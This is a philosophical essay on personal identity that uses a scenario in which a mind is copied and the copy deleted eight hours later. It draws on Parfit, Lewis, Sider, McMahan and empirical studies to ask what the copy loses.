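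The mind at 8:55 has some reason to hesitate. Relation R connects it to the copy at 16:59 as well as to the original, so it has reason for special concern about both. If the copy will spend its last hour in terror, the mind at 8:55 should care about that as it would care about an hour of its own terror on any other day.

Parfit argued in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that the ordinary notion of self-interest is poorly suited to relation R. Self-interest belongs to a person and gives equal weight to every part of that person's life. Relation R holds between person-stages, so Parfit proposes a notion that is relative to a time as well as a person, which is what is best from someone's present point of view. On Monday, then, the arrangement can be good from the mind's point of view at 8:55 and bad from the copy's at 16:59, without either being mistaken.

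The technician might answer the copy's complaint by saying that it agreed. Under the non-branching criterion of identity this is false, because someone else agreed and the copy only quasi-remembers doing so. Several accounts discussed below imply that the copy did agree. But a patient who has signed a consent form still has reason to dread the pain of the operation. Consent affects whether the technician wrongs the copy, and perhaps whether the copy may refuse, but it doesn't give the copy anyone who will continue it.

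It is also doubtful that this kind of consent could bind the copy. People who volunteer for something dangerous can usually withdraw until it starts. The copy has a better case for withdrawing than most volunteers, because it would be giving up the only future it could have, while the mind that consented in the morning was giving up one of two.

Remembering the morning's calm doesn't help the copy much either. It can recall why agreeing seemed reasonable, but the main reason was that somebody would continue the mind that agreed at 8:55, and nobody will continue the copy. Only reasons that never depended on having a continuer can still apply in the afternoon.

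Some philosophers would say that the mind shouldn't have been calm even before the split. Heidi Savage's *What Matters in Survival* (2018) calls them Parfitian singularists. They agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but hold that at most one future individual can preserve what does. Savage collects several reasons for this view, including that people can hardly imagine themselves into a future with two continuers, that rational planning presupposes a single future self to carry out the plans, and that two successors could not sensibly share one person's property and obligations. These reasons seem weak on Monday, when there are two successors for only eight hours. If they did succeed, the mind at 8:55 would lose its reason to be calm, and the copy would gain nothing.

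### Two persons with one past

The copy's position looks different if it already existed at 8:55, as David Lewis's account implies. Lewis takes a person to be a whole made up of person-stages, each R-related to all the others. The stages before 9:00 form one such whole with the copy's stages and another with the original's later stages. The copy's afternoon stages are not R-related to the original's, so they cannot belong to the same whole.

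On this account, there were two persons all along, and they shared every stage until 9:00. The copy lived through Sunday and agreed to the arrangement at 8:55. One of the two persons present at 8:55 also had only about eight hours left.

Lewis has to explain why nobody would have counted two people on Sunday. He says we sometimes count by a relation other than identity. If two roads run together along the stretch that a walker has to cross, we can correctly tell her that she must cross one road. In the same way, two persons who share their present stage count as one for now. Sider (1996) replies in *All the World's a Stage* that we always count by identity, and that the walker wants to know how many stretches of road she will cross. If someone alone in a room hears over the telephone that it really contains two people, learning that there is only one when we count by identity-at-the-present-time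 would not satisfy him.

Parfit compares Lewis's account to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. He points out that the person before a division is just like any ordinary single person. Lewis counts two only because of what will happen later.

Lewis accepts this drawback because he wants to hold both that identity is what matters in survival and that relation R is what matters. These claims seem to conflict in My Division. On his account, though, two stages are R-related exactly when some person has both, so he concludes that the claims agree.

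### The wrong person

Parfit objects that the two claims agree only about stages. At 8:55 the copy's present stage is R-related to the original's stage on Tuesday, so if relation R is what matters in the copy's survival, the copy at 8:55 has what matters on Tuesday. But the Tuesday stage belongs only to the original, a different person who once shared stages with the copy, so Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?"

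He traces the problem to an assumption that is harmless in ordinary lives. Lewis decides whether someone will have a certain future stage by asking whether that stage and the person's present stage belong to the same person. These two questions have the same answer if nobody ever shares a stage, but on Monday their answers differ. The Tuesday stage and the stage at 8:55 do belong to one person, the original, but it doesn't follow that the Tuesday stage is the copy's. If Lewis insisted that it did follow, each later stage would belong to both persons, and his description of the case would fail.

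In Parfit's version of the objection, both people survive the division. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, makes the objection harder to answer by supposing that one of them, C1, dies soon afterwards while the other, C2, lives for many years. The deleted copy corresponds to C1 and the original to C2.

Lewis grants that if C1 had wanted C1 in particular to live for a long time, events would not have satisfied that desire. But he argues that C1 could not have had this desire before the division. The shared stage does the thinking for both persons, so they have every thought in common, and neither can have a self-interested wish for C1 that is not equally a wish for C2. The closest they can come to an ordinary desire to survive is a plural desire, either the weak one that at least one of us survive or the strong one that all of us survive.

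The weak desire is satisfied for C1, because C2 lives on. The strong desire is not, but Lewis doesn't think it can be what counts. If C1 has the strong desire, so does C2, and it is no better satisfied for C2, who plainly has what matters in survival.

Lewis extends this to people who do not know they are about to divide. They think "let me survive", but "me" does not refer to a single person, so nothing could satisfy the thought as it stands. Since C2's desire to survive is satisfied, and C1's is the same desire, Lewis infers that they must also have had the weak plural desire without noticing it. He adds that the rest of us must have it too.

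The first three rows below give Lewis's verdicts, applied to Monday. The last two extend his account to the afternoon.

| Desire | Who has it | Time | Is it satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let at least one of us survive | Copy and original, in one thought | 8:55 | Yes |
| Let all of us survive | Copy and original, in one thought | 8:55 | No |
| Let me survive | Copy and original, in one thought | 8:55 | No, because "me" picks out nobody in particular |
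| Let me survive | Copy alone | 16:59 | No |
| Let me survive | Original alone | 16:59 | Yes |

Lewis's reply depends on stage-sharing, which ends at 9:00. By the afternoon the copy does its own thinking. When it thinks "let me survive", "me" refers only to the copy, and Lewis concedes that such a desire would go unsatisfied.

The copy might try to hold on to the weak desire it had in the morning. In Lewis's exact version of that desire, a stage wants to be such that "some continuant of which it is a stage survives", where a continuant is a person who lasts through time. The stage at 8:55 belongs to two continuants, one of which survives. The copy's stage at 16:59 belongs to only one, which ends a minute later. So the same desire is satisfied in the morning and frustrated in the afternoon. The copy can still hope that at least one of the two lives, but it would now be hoping for someone else's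 survival, as one might hope for a brother's.

Sider thinks the reply fails even for the morning, because what matters to people does not depend on what they are able to want. A man in a coma wants nothing, but if he will wake in a year and be tortured, that is already bad for him. So even if the copy at 8:55 cannot form a wish about its own future in particular, its having such a short future may still be bad for it. I find this argument hard to resist if there are two persons before the split, and that is a good reason to doubt that there are.

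### Survival insurance

To test which plural desire people have, Lewis uses an insurance scheme from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. Technicians record the customer's mind from time to time, and if the customer dies in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. The scheme satisfies the weak desire but not the strong one, because the customer who has the accident dies. Lewis thinks that anyone who would be fairly satisfied with the scheme, apart from worries about the new body, mainly has the weak desire.

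But the customer decides to join before the recording. To see what they have reason to want afterwards, suppose that the company charges in two instalments. The first, due on Monday morning, pays for the recording. The second, due on Monday evening, pays for the new body if the customer dies that night. The customer has an obvious reason to pay the first instalment, because the person who wakes from the recording will continue them as they are at that moment. That person will not continue the customer as they are by the evening. If ordered continuity is what matters, the customer then has no reason of special concern to pay the second instalment, although they might pay it for their family's sake.

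Most people who liked the scheme would probably pay both instalments without noticing a difference. Parfit could cite this to support his claim that a short branch is about as good as survival. But it might equally show that people judge such schemes as a whole, from their point of view when they sign up. Willingness to pay the second instalment is the better guide to the copy's prospects, because that payment comes after the split.

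### When one outlives the other

Lewis's difficulties come from trying to keep identity as what matters. In *The unimportance of being any future person*, Gustafsson (2017) suggests that nobody should try to do this. His argument also relies on a division in which one product outlives the other.

Gustafsson distinguishes two readings of the claim that identity matters. On the strong reading, someone has reason for special concern about a particular future person if and only if they are that person. On the weak reading, someone has reason for special concern about somebody's well-being at a future time if and only if they are identical with someone alive at that time. My Division refutes the strong reading but, as the philosopher Jens Johansson pointed out, not the weak one. The patient may be either Lefty or Righty, with no fact about which. Someone alive after the operation would then be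 the patient, which satisfies the weak reading.

In Gustafsson's extension, Righty dies first and Lefty lives on as Old Lefty. The patient has reason for special concern about Old Lefty because, as in My Division, the success of the other transplant can't take that reason away. On the weak reading, the patient must then be identical with someone alive at that time. That person must be Old Lefty, since nobody else alive by then could be the patient or is someone the patient has reason for special concern about. Old Lefty is Lefty, so the patient is Lefty and not Righty.

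That conclusion is arbitrary, since nothing before or during the operation favours Lefty. His longer life can't explain it. Gustafsson notes that both could live for decades and Lefty could outlast Righty by only a few moments, which could hardly settle who the patient was decades earlier. He concludes that identity isn't what matters on the weak reading either.

The Monday case fits this pattern, with the copy in Righty's place and the original in Lefty's. The case is not quite symmetrical, because the original stays on the old hardware. Someone who cares about hardware could therefore have a non-arbitrary reason to say that the mind at 8:55 is the original. Moving the mind to two new machines at 9:00 would make the case symmetrical.

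The copy might welcome Gustafsson's conclusion. If the mind at 8:55 can have what matters in the original without being the original, then the copy needn't despair just because it is a different person from the original. That is correct, but the copy lacks the relation R that the mind at 8:55 has to the original. Gustafsson's argument is about what the undivided patient has reason to care about, and none of its steps implies that Righty has reason to care about Old Lefty.

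Appealing to indeterminacy does not help the copy either. One could say that what matters is that it not be false that a future person is oneself. Gustafsson mentions this proposal but thinks it fits poorly with the common-sense idea, which is about concern for oneself. Before the split, it might be indeterminate whether the mind will be the original. But at 16:59 it is plainly false that the copy is the original, so even this weaker requirement would exclude the copy.

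### Persons as stages

Sider keeps Lewis's stages but holds that each of us is a single stage, rather than the long whole that the stages make up. On his view, "Ted was once a boy" means that some past stage was a boy and stands in what Sider calls the I-relation to Ted. This is the same relation that Lewis thinks unites the stages of a single person. "Ted will be an old man" works in the same way, with a later stage.

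On this view, there is only one person in the machine at 8:55, because there is only one stage. The mind can truly say "I will be the copy, and I will be the original", since each of the two later stages is suitably related to it, but not "I will be both the copy and the original", since that would require a single later stage that was both. Sider can also keep a version of the idea that identity matters. What happens to a future person matters to me if and only if I will be that person, and the mind at 8:55 will be the copy and will be the original.

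In the afternoon the speaker is a different stage. If the I-relation is ordered continuity, "I will be the original" is false when the copy says it at 16:59, although it was true when the mind said it at 8:55. Since the copy was the mind, it can also correctly say, "I was going to be alive on Tuesday, and now I'm not going to be". In an ordinary life, this would mean that something had gone wrong in the meantime, but the copy can say it even when the day has gone exactly to plan.

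Sider says that his view is compatible with different theories of the I-relation. The copy could therefore take the relation to be unordered continuity instead, which would make "I will be the original" true at 16:59. But the same relation also applies to claims about the past. The original was answering letters at noon, and the same kind of chain connects its stage at noon to the copy's stage at 16:59. So the copy would have to say "I was answering letters at noon", though it spent noon drafting a report and has no memory of any letters.

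Sider thinks that words like "will" can express different relations in different contexts. Suppose a copper coin is melted down on Tuesday. On Monday the coin and the lump of copper are the same thing, yet the lump will exist after the melting and the coin will not, because we use one relation when we speak of the coin and another when we speak of the lump. The copy could likewise say that it has no future as a thinker but does have one as a member of a lineage. Both statements may be true, but this does not help us decide which relation gives the copy reason for special concern.

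Stage theory faces objections that have nothing to do with copying. It implies that a person is momentary and survives only in the sense that suitable later stages exist. A common complaint is that a later stage is somebody else, so its good fortune is no concern of mine. Sider answers that I am the one who is going to enjoy it, even if a later stage makes this true. The original can give the same answer on Monday evening, but the copy can't unless it chooses the relation that also makes the original's lunchtime its own.

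### One person before, two after

We could also say that the copy and the original used to be one person and are now two. *Parfit on Division*, a paper on the My Division chapter, calls this view "tensed identity" and criticizes Parfit for only alluding to objections to it. The view is close to what many people would say if they had never read any philosophy. But it implies that things can be identical at one time and distinct at another, which the usual logic of identity doesn't permit.

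The paper itself favors leaving the patient's fate indeterminate until someone gives a good reason to settle it. Neither proposal changes the copy's prospects. Having once been the same person as someone doesn't make their future yours, just as having been a citizen of a country that later split doesn't make you a citizen of both successors.

### A person as a type

If a person is a type, as a novel is, then the copy and the original are two instances, or tokens, of one person. Deleting the copy leaves one instance, so the person survives, just as a novel survives when someone burns one printed copy. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, a paper on legal and moral responsibility, rejects Lewis's overlapping persons and uses the type-token distinction to allow for branching.

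Section 99 of *Reasons and Persons* discusses an earlier version of this idea. Bernard Williams had compared loving a type of person to loving a work of art that exists in many copies, and Parfit distinguishes such love from ordinary love for a particular person.

It isn't obvious which type the copy is supposed to belong to. If the type includes everything in the copy's mind at 16:59, the original is not an instance of it. The original is an instance of a broader type that includes only the character and memories the mind had at 9:00, but it would have been one on Tuesday whatever the copy had done all day. So the copy's type survives only if we define it to exclude everything the copy has thought since the split.

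Pain is also a problem for the type view. Suppose the copy is in severe pain and the original is not. The type view can say that the person is in pain, since one instance of that person is. But the copy feels the pain, and types don't feel anything. Moving the pain to the original would matter a great deal to both of them, even though the person would be in pain either way. If we look at instances to decide who will suffer, we need a reason to look at types instead to decide who will die.

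A type may also be too hard to destroy. The technician could delete both minds and all the backups, and the type would still exist in the sense that a lost novel does, because somebody could write it again. One can add the condition that a person survives only while at least one instance is running. The copy is then an instance of a person who survives, but this person can survive the end of any particular train of thought.

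A related view, branching identity, avoids abstract types. It holds that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, so after a scan that leaves the brain intact, it continues in both the brain and the upload. This supports the mind's expectation at 8:55 that it will wake up as each of the two. But the copy's structure at 16:59 includes the afternoon, and nobody's structure on Tuesday continues from it. Even if we count the copy and the original as one person, that person has two streams of consciousness, and the copy's complaint is about the one that stops on Monday.

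In the comparison of accounts below, the copy has a future if it, or the person it is an instance of, exists after 17:00.

| Account | Persons at 8:55 | Persons at 16:59 | A future for the copy? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-branching criterion | One | Two new ones | No | The original is also new at 9:00 |
| Overlapping persons | Two, sharing a stage | Two | No | Two people in one mind before the split |
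| Stages, ordered continuity | One | Two | No | Persons are momentary |
| Stages, unordered continuity | One | Two | Yes | The copy also did the original's work at noon |
| Tensed identity | One | Two | No | One thing can become two |
| Person as a type | One | One, with two instances | Yes | A person's survival can leave out everything the copy has thought since 9:00 |

### What people say about one person in two places

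The type view has an advantage that philosophers may have underrated. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested the assumption that ordinary people refuse to say that one person is in two places at once. They ran six online experiments with 656 participants in total, all in the United States. Each participant read a story about a man called Derek and answered questions about it.

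In the first experiment, Derek steps into a machine on Earth that scans him and leaves his house empty. In one version of the story, a figure emerges on Venus and hugs his wife. In the other, a second figure also emerges on Mars and hugs his mother. Participants chose the best description of what had happened and marked where Derek was. The second experiment replaced the scanner with a transplant of half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In the later experiments, Derek fetches belongings from two planets. The numbers below exclude the control groups in the first, second and sixth experiments, who read about only one new Derek.

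| Experiment | All participants | What the story tested | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Scanning and transmission | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | 101 | Divided brain | 73% | 51% |
| 3 | 101 | Fetching clothes or infant children | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | 154 | Staying for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| 5 | 100 | Different changes in body weight | 77% | 88% |
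| 6 | 100 | Short story with exact clock times | 70% | 79% |

The control groups show that participants weren't just ticking every box. In the first experiment, only 2% of those who read about a single traveller placed Derek on both planets. In the fourth, whether the two figures stayed away for a second or a week made no detectable difference.

These results count against anyone who says that the type view is absurd on its face. They are weaker evidence that the deleted copy survives, partly because of how the stories end. In the third to sixth experiments, both figures step back into the machine and a single man arrives on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other, or with a child in each arm. Derek is whole again at the end, like the student in Parfit's Physics Exam, whereas the copy is deleted without any such reunion. In the first two experiments, where the two figures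 stay apart, only about half of the participants placed Derek in both locations. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier participants had to say where Derek was at the end of the story, while the later ones had to say whether he had been in each place at any point.

The two figures also think very little while they are apart. Weaver and Turri say they did not test what happens when the two develop different beliefs, preferences and memories, and suggest that drastic psychological change might lead people to count two persons. None of the stories has one figure die while the other goes home. In a closer test, participants would learn that the machine on Mars is about to destroy the man who has spent a week there, and that the man on Venus will return safely to Earth. They would then say whether the man on Mars has anything to fear. Someone who had just said that Derek was on both planets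 could still answer yes.

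## Reasons for calm that need no survivor, and what the copy still loses

Suppose the man on Mars has something to fear, because nobody will continue him after the machine destroys him. If ordered continuity is what matters, the copy is in the same position at 16:59. The copy could still have reasons for calm that don't depend on having a future. Parfit believed reductionism gave him such a reason by showing him that death involves less than people suppose.

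### Parfit's liberation

In Section 95 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes what happened when he stopped believing in a further fact. Until then, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. Then the walls disappeared. The difference between his life and other people's seemed smaller, and he cared less about his death.

Parfit replaces the thought "I shall be dead" with a description of what death involves. There will be later experiences, but no chain of memories or intentions will connect them to his present ones. Looser relations will remain, since people will remember him, his ideas will influence some of their thoughts, and somebody may act on his advice. He thinks this is all there is to the fact that nobody living will be him, and asks whether it can matter all that much. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he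 writes that under a description like this "my death seems to disappear".

The copy can describe its deletion in the same way. After 17:00, nobody will remember the conversation that changed its mind about the colleague, and nobody will carry out the resolution it made at 15:00. Somebody may still read the report it drafted. This description doesn't mention the original, so the original's survival adds nothing to whatever comfort the copy finds in it. The description would be just as true if the technician deleted both minds at 17:00. It would also suit someone who had never been copied. Parfit expects such thoughts to help, for example, on the night before a firing squad, when no replica is waiting to take over.

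It is also unclear why the new description should be comforting. Parfit holds that relation R is what matters in survival, and on his description relation R will be absent. If R matters as much as people believe identity does, he has only described more exactly what is bad about dying. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, reports Patrick Hummel's related objection that consolation by redescription seems to treat language as more important than reality. Parfit makes the same complaint about people who think it matters whether a future person can be called "me".

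Parfit's best answer is that the description corrects a mistake, because people dread losing a further fact that they never had. But the copy may still dread losing relation R itself. Parfit denies that a reductionist must value R as much as people now value identity, since people may value identity so highly only because they believe in the further fact. How much this consoles the copy depends on how much reason for special concern R provides without that fact.

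### The Extreme and Moderate Claims

What Parfit calls the Extreme Claim is that, if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. The Moderate Claim is that relation R gives people such a reason.

Several philosophers have accepted the Extreme Claim or something close to it. Richard Swinburne, who rejects reductionism, thinks that if identity were only physical and psychological continuity, we ought to be indifferent whether we live or die. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. The reductionist John Perry argues that people have some reason to prevent anybody's pain, but that the fact that a pain will be their own gives them no further reason unless it would interfere with their present projects.

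In the argument for the Extreme Claim, someone who believes in the further fact may think that only this fact justifies special concern. If they discover that there is no such fact, they can keep the rest of their view and conclude that nothing justifies special concern.

Parfit once answered that the continuities might look trivial beside the further fact and yet be supremely important without it, as the moon dominates the sky once the sun has set. He came to think this a bad reply, because an opponent can say that night is not day. He also considers the argument that our concern for our children doesn't rest on our being identical to them, so perhaps concern for ourselves needn't rest on identity either. But a defender of the Extreme Claim can ask why we should be specially concerned now about what will happen to our children later. Concern for a child also differs from concern for oneself,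 because a parent can be more distressed by a child's coming pain than by their own but cannot anticipate feeling the child's pain. Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and that he knows of no argument that refutes either.

If the Extreme Claim is true, the copy has no special reason to mind being deleted, but neither does the original, and the copy has no special reason to dread severe pain at 16:30. Few people who hope to reassure the copy would want to accept all of this. The copy would also still have whatever reason anyone has to regret that a good life is about to end, so at best it could regard its own deletion as people regard the deaths of strangers.

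Under the Moderate Claim, the copy has more to regret, because the life it would have had has special importance. Parfit's own feelings were closer to this claim. He reports that he came to care less about his future, though still much more than he would about a stranger's, and that he would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would later be in great pain.

### Whether denying the self reduces fear

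Wilkinson says an argument offers rational consolation if it shows that we have reason to care less about death, and psychological consolation if thinking about the argument makes us care less. The copy mainly needs the rational kind, but Parfit claims that reductionism offers some of each. Psychologists can test for the psychological kind by studying whether people who reject a lasting self are less afraid of death.

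In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected people who deny a lasting self to fear death less. They first asked 520 people to rate how much they would resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The sample included 101 Americans, 60 Hindus in India, 99 Bhutanese, 200 lay Tibetans and 60 Tibetan Buddhist monastics. The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1, and every monastic answered 0 for five years. In a partly overlapping sample of similar size, 95% of the monastics said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same anyway. Only 9% of non-religious Americans said this, and no American Christians did. Yet on a 31-item questionnaire about dying in a year's time, the monastics showed significantly greater fear than any other group. They were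 also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

Wilkinson, however, reports that the monastics were no more afraid overall and scored higher only on questions about the annihilation of the self. Nichols and colleagues, summarizing their own study, write that the monastics were more afraid overall, as does the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar in *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death*. Parfit's experience would lead one to expect the monastics to be less afraid, but they were not on either account.

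This is still weak evidence about reductionism, because monastics differ from lay people in many ways. For example, Wilkinson suggests that meditating regularly on dying might make monastics more anxious about it. Their doctrine may also differ from Parfit's view. He interprets some Buddhist texts to mean that there are no persons, but he thinks persons exist and consist in other facts. The study also measured only how afraid people were, so it can't show whether the copy would be right to be afraid.

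One of Wilkinson's explanations does apply to the copy. People who feel little connection to themselves in five years may not mind losing those years, but they may still fear losing tomorrow and next week. Even the monastics reported some continuity over a week and a year. The copy is about to lose Tuesday, and Parfit's claims about distant selves would not make that day feel remote to it.

### Looking back instead of forward

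Parfit offers another consolation that doesn't require a survivor. As Wilkinson explains, Parfit imagines a man called Timeless, who cares equally about the past and the future. Learning of a forgotten pain makes him as sad as learning of a future one. When he is about to die, he has nothing to look forward to, but he can enjoy looking back on his whole life as much as other people enjoy looking ahead.

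The copy has plenty to look back on, because it has the same apparent memories of life before Monday as the original. A reductionist who thinks identity is not what matters can treat quasi-memories of a happy childhood as a good substitute for memories of it, even if those years belong to someone else because the copy began to exist only at 9:00.

This attitude would stop the copy from becoming more distressed as 17:00 approached. Wilkinson says that someone like Timeless who learned he would die next month at 49 would have no more reason to fear it than if he had heard the news ten years earlier. But he would still have reason to regret a premature death, because a shorter life contains less that is good. By the same reasoning, the copy would still have reason to regret the years it won't have. Wilkinson also doubts that people can give up their bias towards the future.

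### Aims the original can carry on

The reasons for calm given so far would console the copy just as much if the original were deleted too. The original's survival does matter to the copy's aims, because the copy can hope that the original achieves their shared ambitions. The copy can also wish the original well, but it can't look forward to the original's life. Parfit admits that he wouldn't look forward to the life of a replica who took over where he left off, although he thinks reductionism may leave such anticipation without any basis.

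The replica in the Branch-Line Case tries to comfort the traveller by promising to finish his book. Whether such a promise helps the copy depends on what the copy wants. Anyone can satisfy a desire that something be done, but a desire to do or experience something is satisfied only if the right person does or experiences it. The timing of the aim also matters, because the original won't know about aims the copy formed after the split unless somebody tells it.

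| The copy's aim | When it arose | Could the original satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| That a sister gets help after her operation | Before 9:00 | Yes, by helping her |
| That a planned novel gets written | Before 9:00 | Yes, by writing it |
| To write that novel | Before 9:00 | No, although the original has the same ambition for itself |
| To hear a concert on Thursday | Before 9:00 | No, although the original will hear it |
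| That the colleague gets a job offer | After 9:00 | Only if the original learns of the aim and agrees |
| To apologise for a quarrel at 16:00 | After 9:00 | No, although the original could apologise on the copy's behalf |

Deletion hardly affects the aims in the first two rows. If the original writes the novel, the copy could have added little by surviving to write it too. The copy also needn't worry about leaving its sister alone, which is one of the worst things about many deaths. Wilkinson argues that grief comes chiefly from losing a relationship with someone. On Tuesday the sister can still talk to the original, who remembers their childhood as well as the copy did. Only someone who became attached to the copy on Monday would have lost anyone.

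The original can carry out the copy's plans, which gives the copy a good reason to be calmer about dying than most people are. This reason depends on the original living on, but it holds even if the copy has no future in the original's life. A friend who knew the plans and cared about them as much could help in the same way. Parfit grants that even a non-reductionist who expects to be neither of the two people produced by his division has reason to want at least one of them to live. That person could finish his book, and the woman he loves would be better off than if both soon died.

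Parfit describes this as concern for someone who can act on one's behalf, and distinguishes it from concern for oneself. Suppose the other person will be in great pain, but the pain won't interfere with the book or upset the woman. An egoist who cared only about his own projects would have no reason to mind, but nobody thinks about their own future pain that way.

The aims that arose on Monday are fewer, but people often act first on what they have just decided, so these aims might have taken up most of the copy's Tuesday. The original could apologise for the quarrel if someone told it what had happened, but it would be apologising for something it didn't say.

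Desires to do things oneself are harder for someone else to fulfil. In discussing My Division, Parfit considers the objection that if his ambition is that *he* be a successful novelist, someone else's success won't fulfil it. He answers that whether he will be that novelist is an empty question, so it would be a mistake to think his ambition is fulfilled only if we call the novelist by his name. This is a good answer for the person about to divide, who is R-related to both people who wake up. But at 16:59 the copy doesn't have the one-way form of that relation to the original, and this is a difference in what happens, not just in what we call it.

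The copy might try to give up these desires and care only that novels get written and concerts take place. That would make deletion easier to accept, but only by making the copy want less from life. Wilkinson similarly worries that if Parfit's ideas console the bereaved by weakening their attachment to those they love, the comfort may not be worth the loss.

### The future the copy would have had

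Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us. On his view, nothing can be bad for the copy after 17:00, because it won't exist. Wilkinson cites Thomas Nagel's opposing view that death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had. Jeff McMahan developed a reductionist version of this view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002).

McMahan's central notion is the time-relative interest. How strong an interest someone now has in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely they are now related, in the ways that justify special concern, to the future self who would enjoy it. How bad a death is for its victim then depends on the value of the future it takes away, discounted wherever those relations would have been weak.

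Parfit defends a similar discount in Section 103 of *Reasons and Persons*. If he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, he can rationally care less about the later one, because by then he will be much less connected to his present self. He assumes for the sake of argument that distance in time cannot matter in itself.

McMahan's account explains why many people think death is worse for a woman of twenty than for a newborn baby, although the baby loses more years. The baby has almost no psychological connections to the adult it would become. The copy has been running for only eight hours, but its interest in living is more like the woman's than the baby's, because it has an adult's memories, plans and character. These would connect the copy to its next ten years as strongly as the original is connected to its own next ten.

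Suppose the copy would live another forty years if the technician left it running, and each year would be worth 10 units of good. The strength of the copy's present interest in any period of that life is the period's value multiplied by the strength of the copy's connection to it.

| Period of the copy's lost life | Value | Connection to the copy at 16:59 | Strength of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
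| First 10 years | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 20 years | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Last 10 years | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | | 200 |

Before discounting, a baby that would have lived for eighty years has twice as much to lose as the copy. If its average connection to those years is 0.1, its interest comes to 80, well below the copy's 200.

Nothing in the table refers to the original, so the copy loses 200 whether the original lives on or the technician deletes them both. The result also does not depend on which causes of continuity a reductionist accepts. McMahan thinks that special concern requires enough of the same brain to go on functioning. If a running process is the software counterpart of a brain, the copy's further life would meet this condition, because the same process could have carried on.

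The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the machine was going to fail for good at 18:00 anyway, the copy loses only an hour by being deleted. Deletion is still a loss even if, as the technician may say, the copy would never have existed without the plan to delete it. That may show that making the copy did it no harm overall, but at 16:59 the copy exists and the technician could still leave it running.

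McMahan's account gives a very different answer from Parfit's defence of short branches because it measures something else. Parfit's defence works best if we count only what the copy has in mind that the original doesn't, and after eight hours there is little of that. McMahan counts the future the copy would have had, and those eight hours could have been the start of another forty years of life.

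This implies that the copy would have lost slightly more if the technician had deleted it at 9:01 instead of 16:59, because it would have lost Monday as well. That is awkward, because many people would think it hardly matters if a copy is deleted after one minute. They might explain this by saying that the original's life replaces the one the copy would have had.

### Whether the original's life is a replacement

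If this explanation is a claim about how much good the world will contain, it is mistaken, at least on Monday. The original would have its forty years whether or not the technician deleted the copy, so deletion leaves one future worth 400 units where there could have been two.

The claim is more plausible if there is only enough computing power to run one of them. The copy's deletion would then make room for the original, and the world would be no worse off than if the technician had kept the copy instead. But a death can be bad for the person who dies even if someone else gains as much as they lose. If a donor's heart gives someone else forty more years, the donor's death is no less bad for the donor.

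A defender could say instead that the original's life is good for the copy, because the two are closely related. Let x be the strength of the copy's connection to the original's future, as a fraction of its connection to its own, and suppose both futures would be equally good. If the copy's own future is worth 200 to it, the original's is worth 200x. How much this reduces the copy's loss depends on how the two values combine. If they add up, the copy has 200 + 200x if it is kept and 200x if it is deleted, so it loses 200 whatever x is. If only the future worth more to the copy counts, deletion takes it from 200 to 200x, a loss of 200(1 − x).

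| Connection to the original's future (x) | Copy's loss if futures add up | Copy's loss if only the better one counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 |

One of Parfit's examples supports counting only one future. In an imaginary community, couples have always had twins, and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. When some couples start having triplets, it would be silly for them to worry that their children have no twins. What matters is having at least one sibling, and Parfit says that, similarly, what matters is having at least one continuer. He also thinks that division would be somewhat better than ordinary survival for some people and somewhat worse for others. If futures simply added up, division should be much better, because it doubles the years to be lived.

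If Parfit is right about this, the mind at 8:55 loses little by agreeing to the deletion, since the original's future is enough for it. The copy loses little only if x is high. One-way continuity makes x zero, so the copy loses 200 on either way of counting. Saying that the original's life can replace the copy's therefore assumes the claim that needed defending, that the copy already has what matters in the original.

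People who think that deletion at 9:01 hardly matters may be assuming that x starts close to 1 and falls as the two minds diverge. A believer in one-way continuity must explain their reaction differently. These people may still be judging the case from the point of view of the mind before the split, or they may have noticed that a copy deleted after a minute leaves no work unfinished and nobody bereaved. Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives the copy a reason to think it would lose less at 9:01 than at 16:59.
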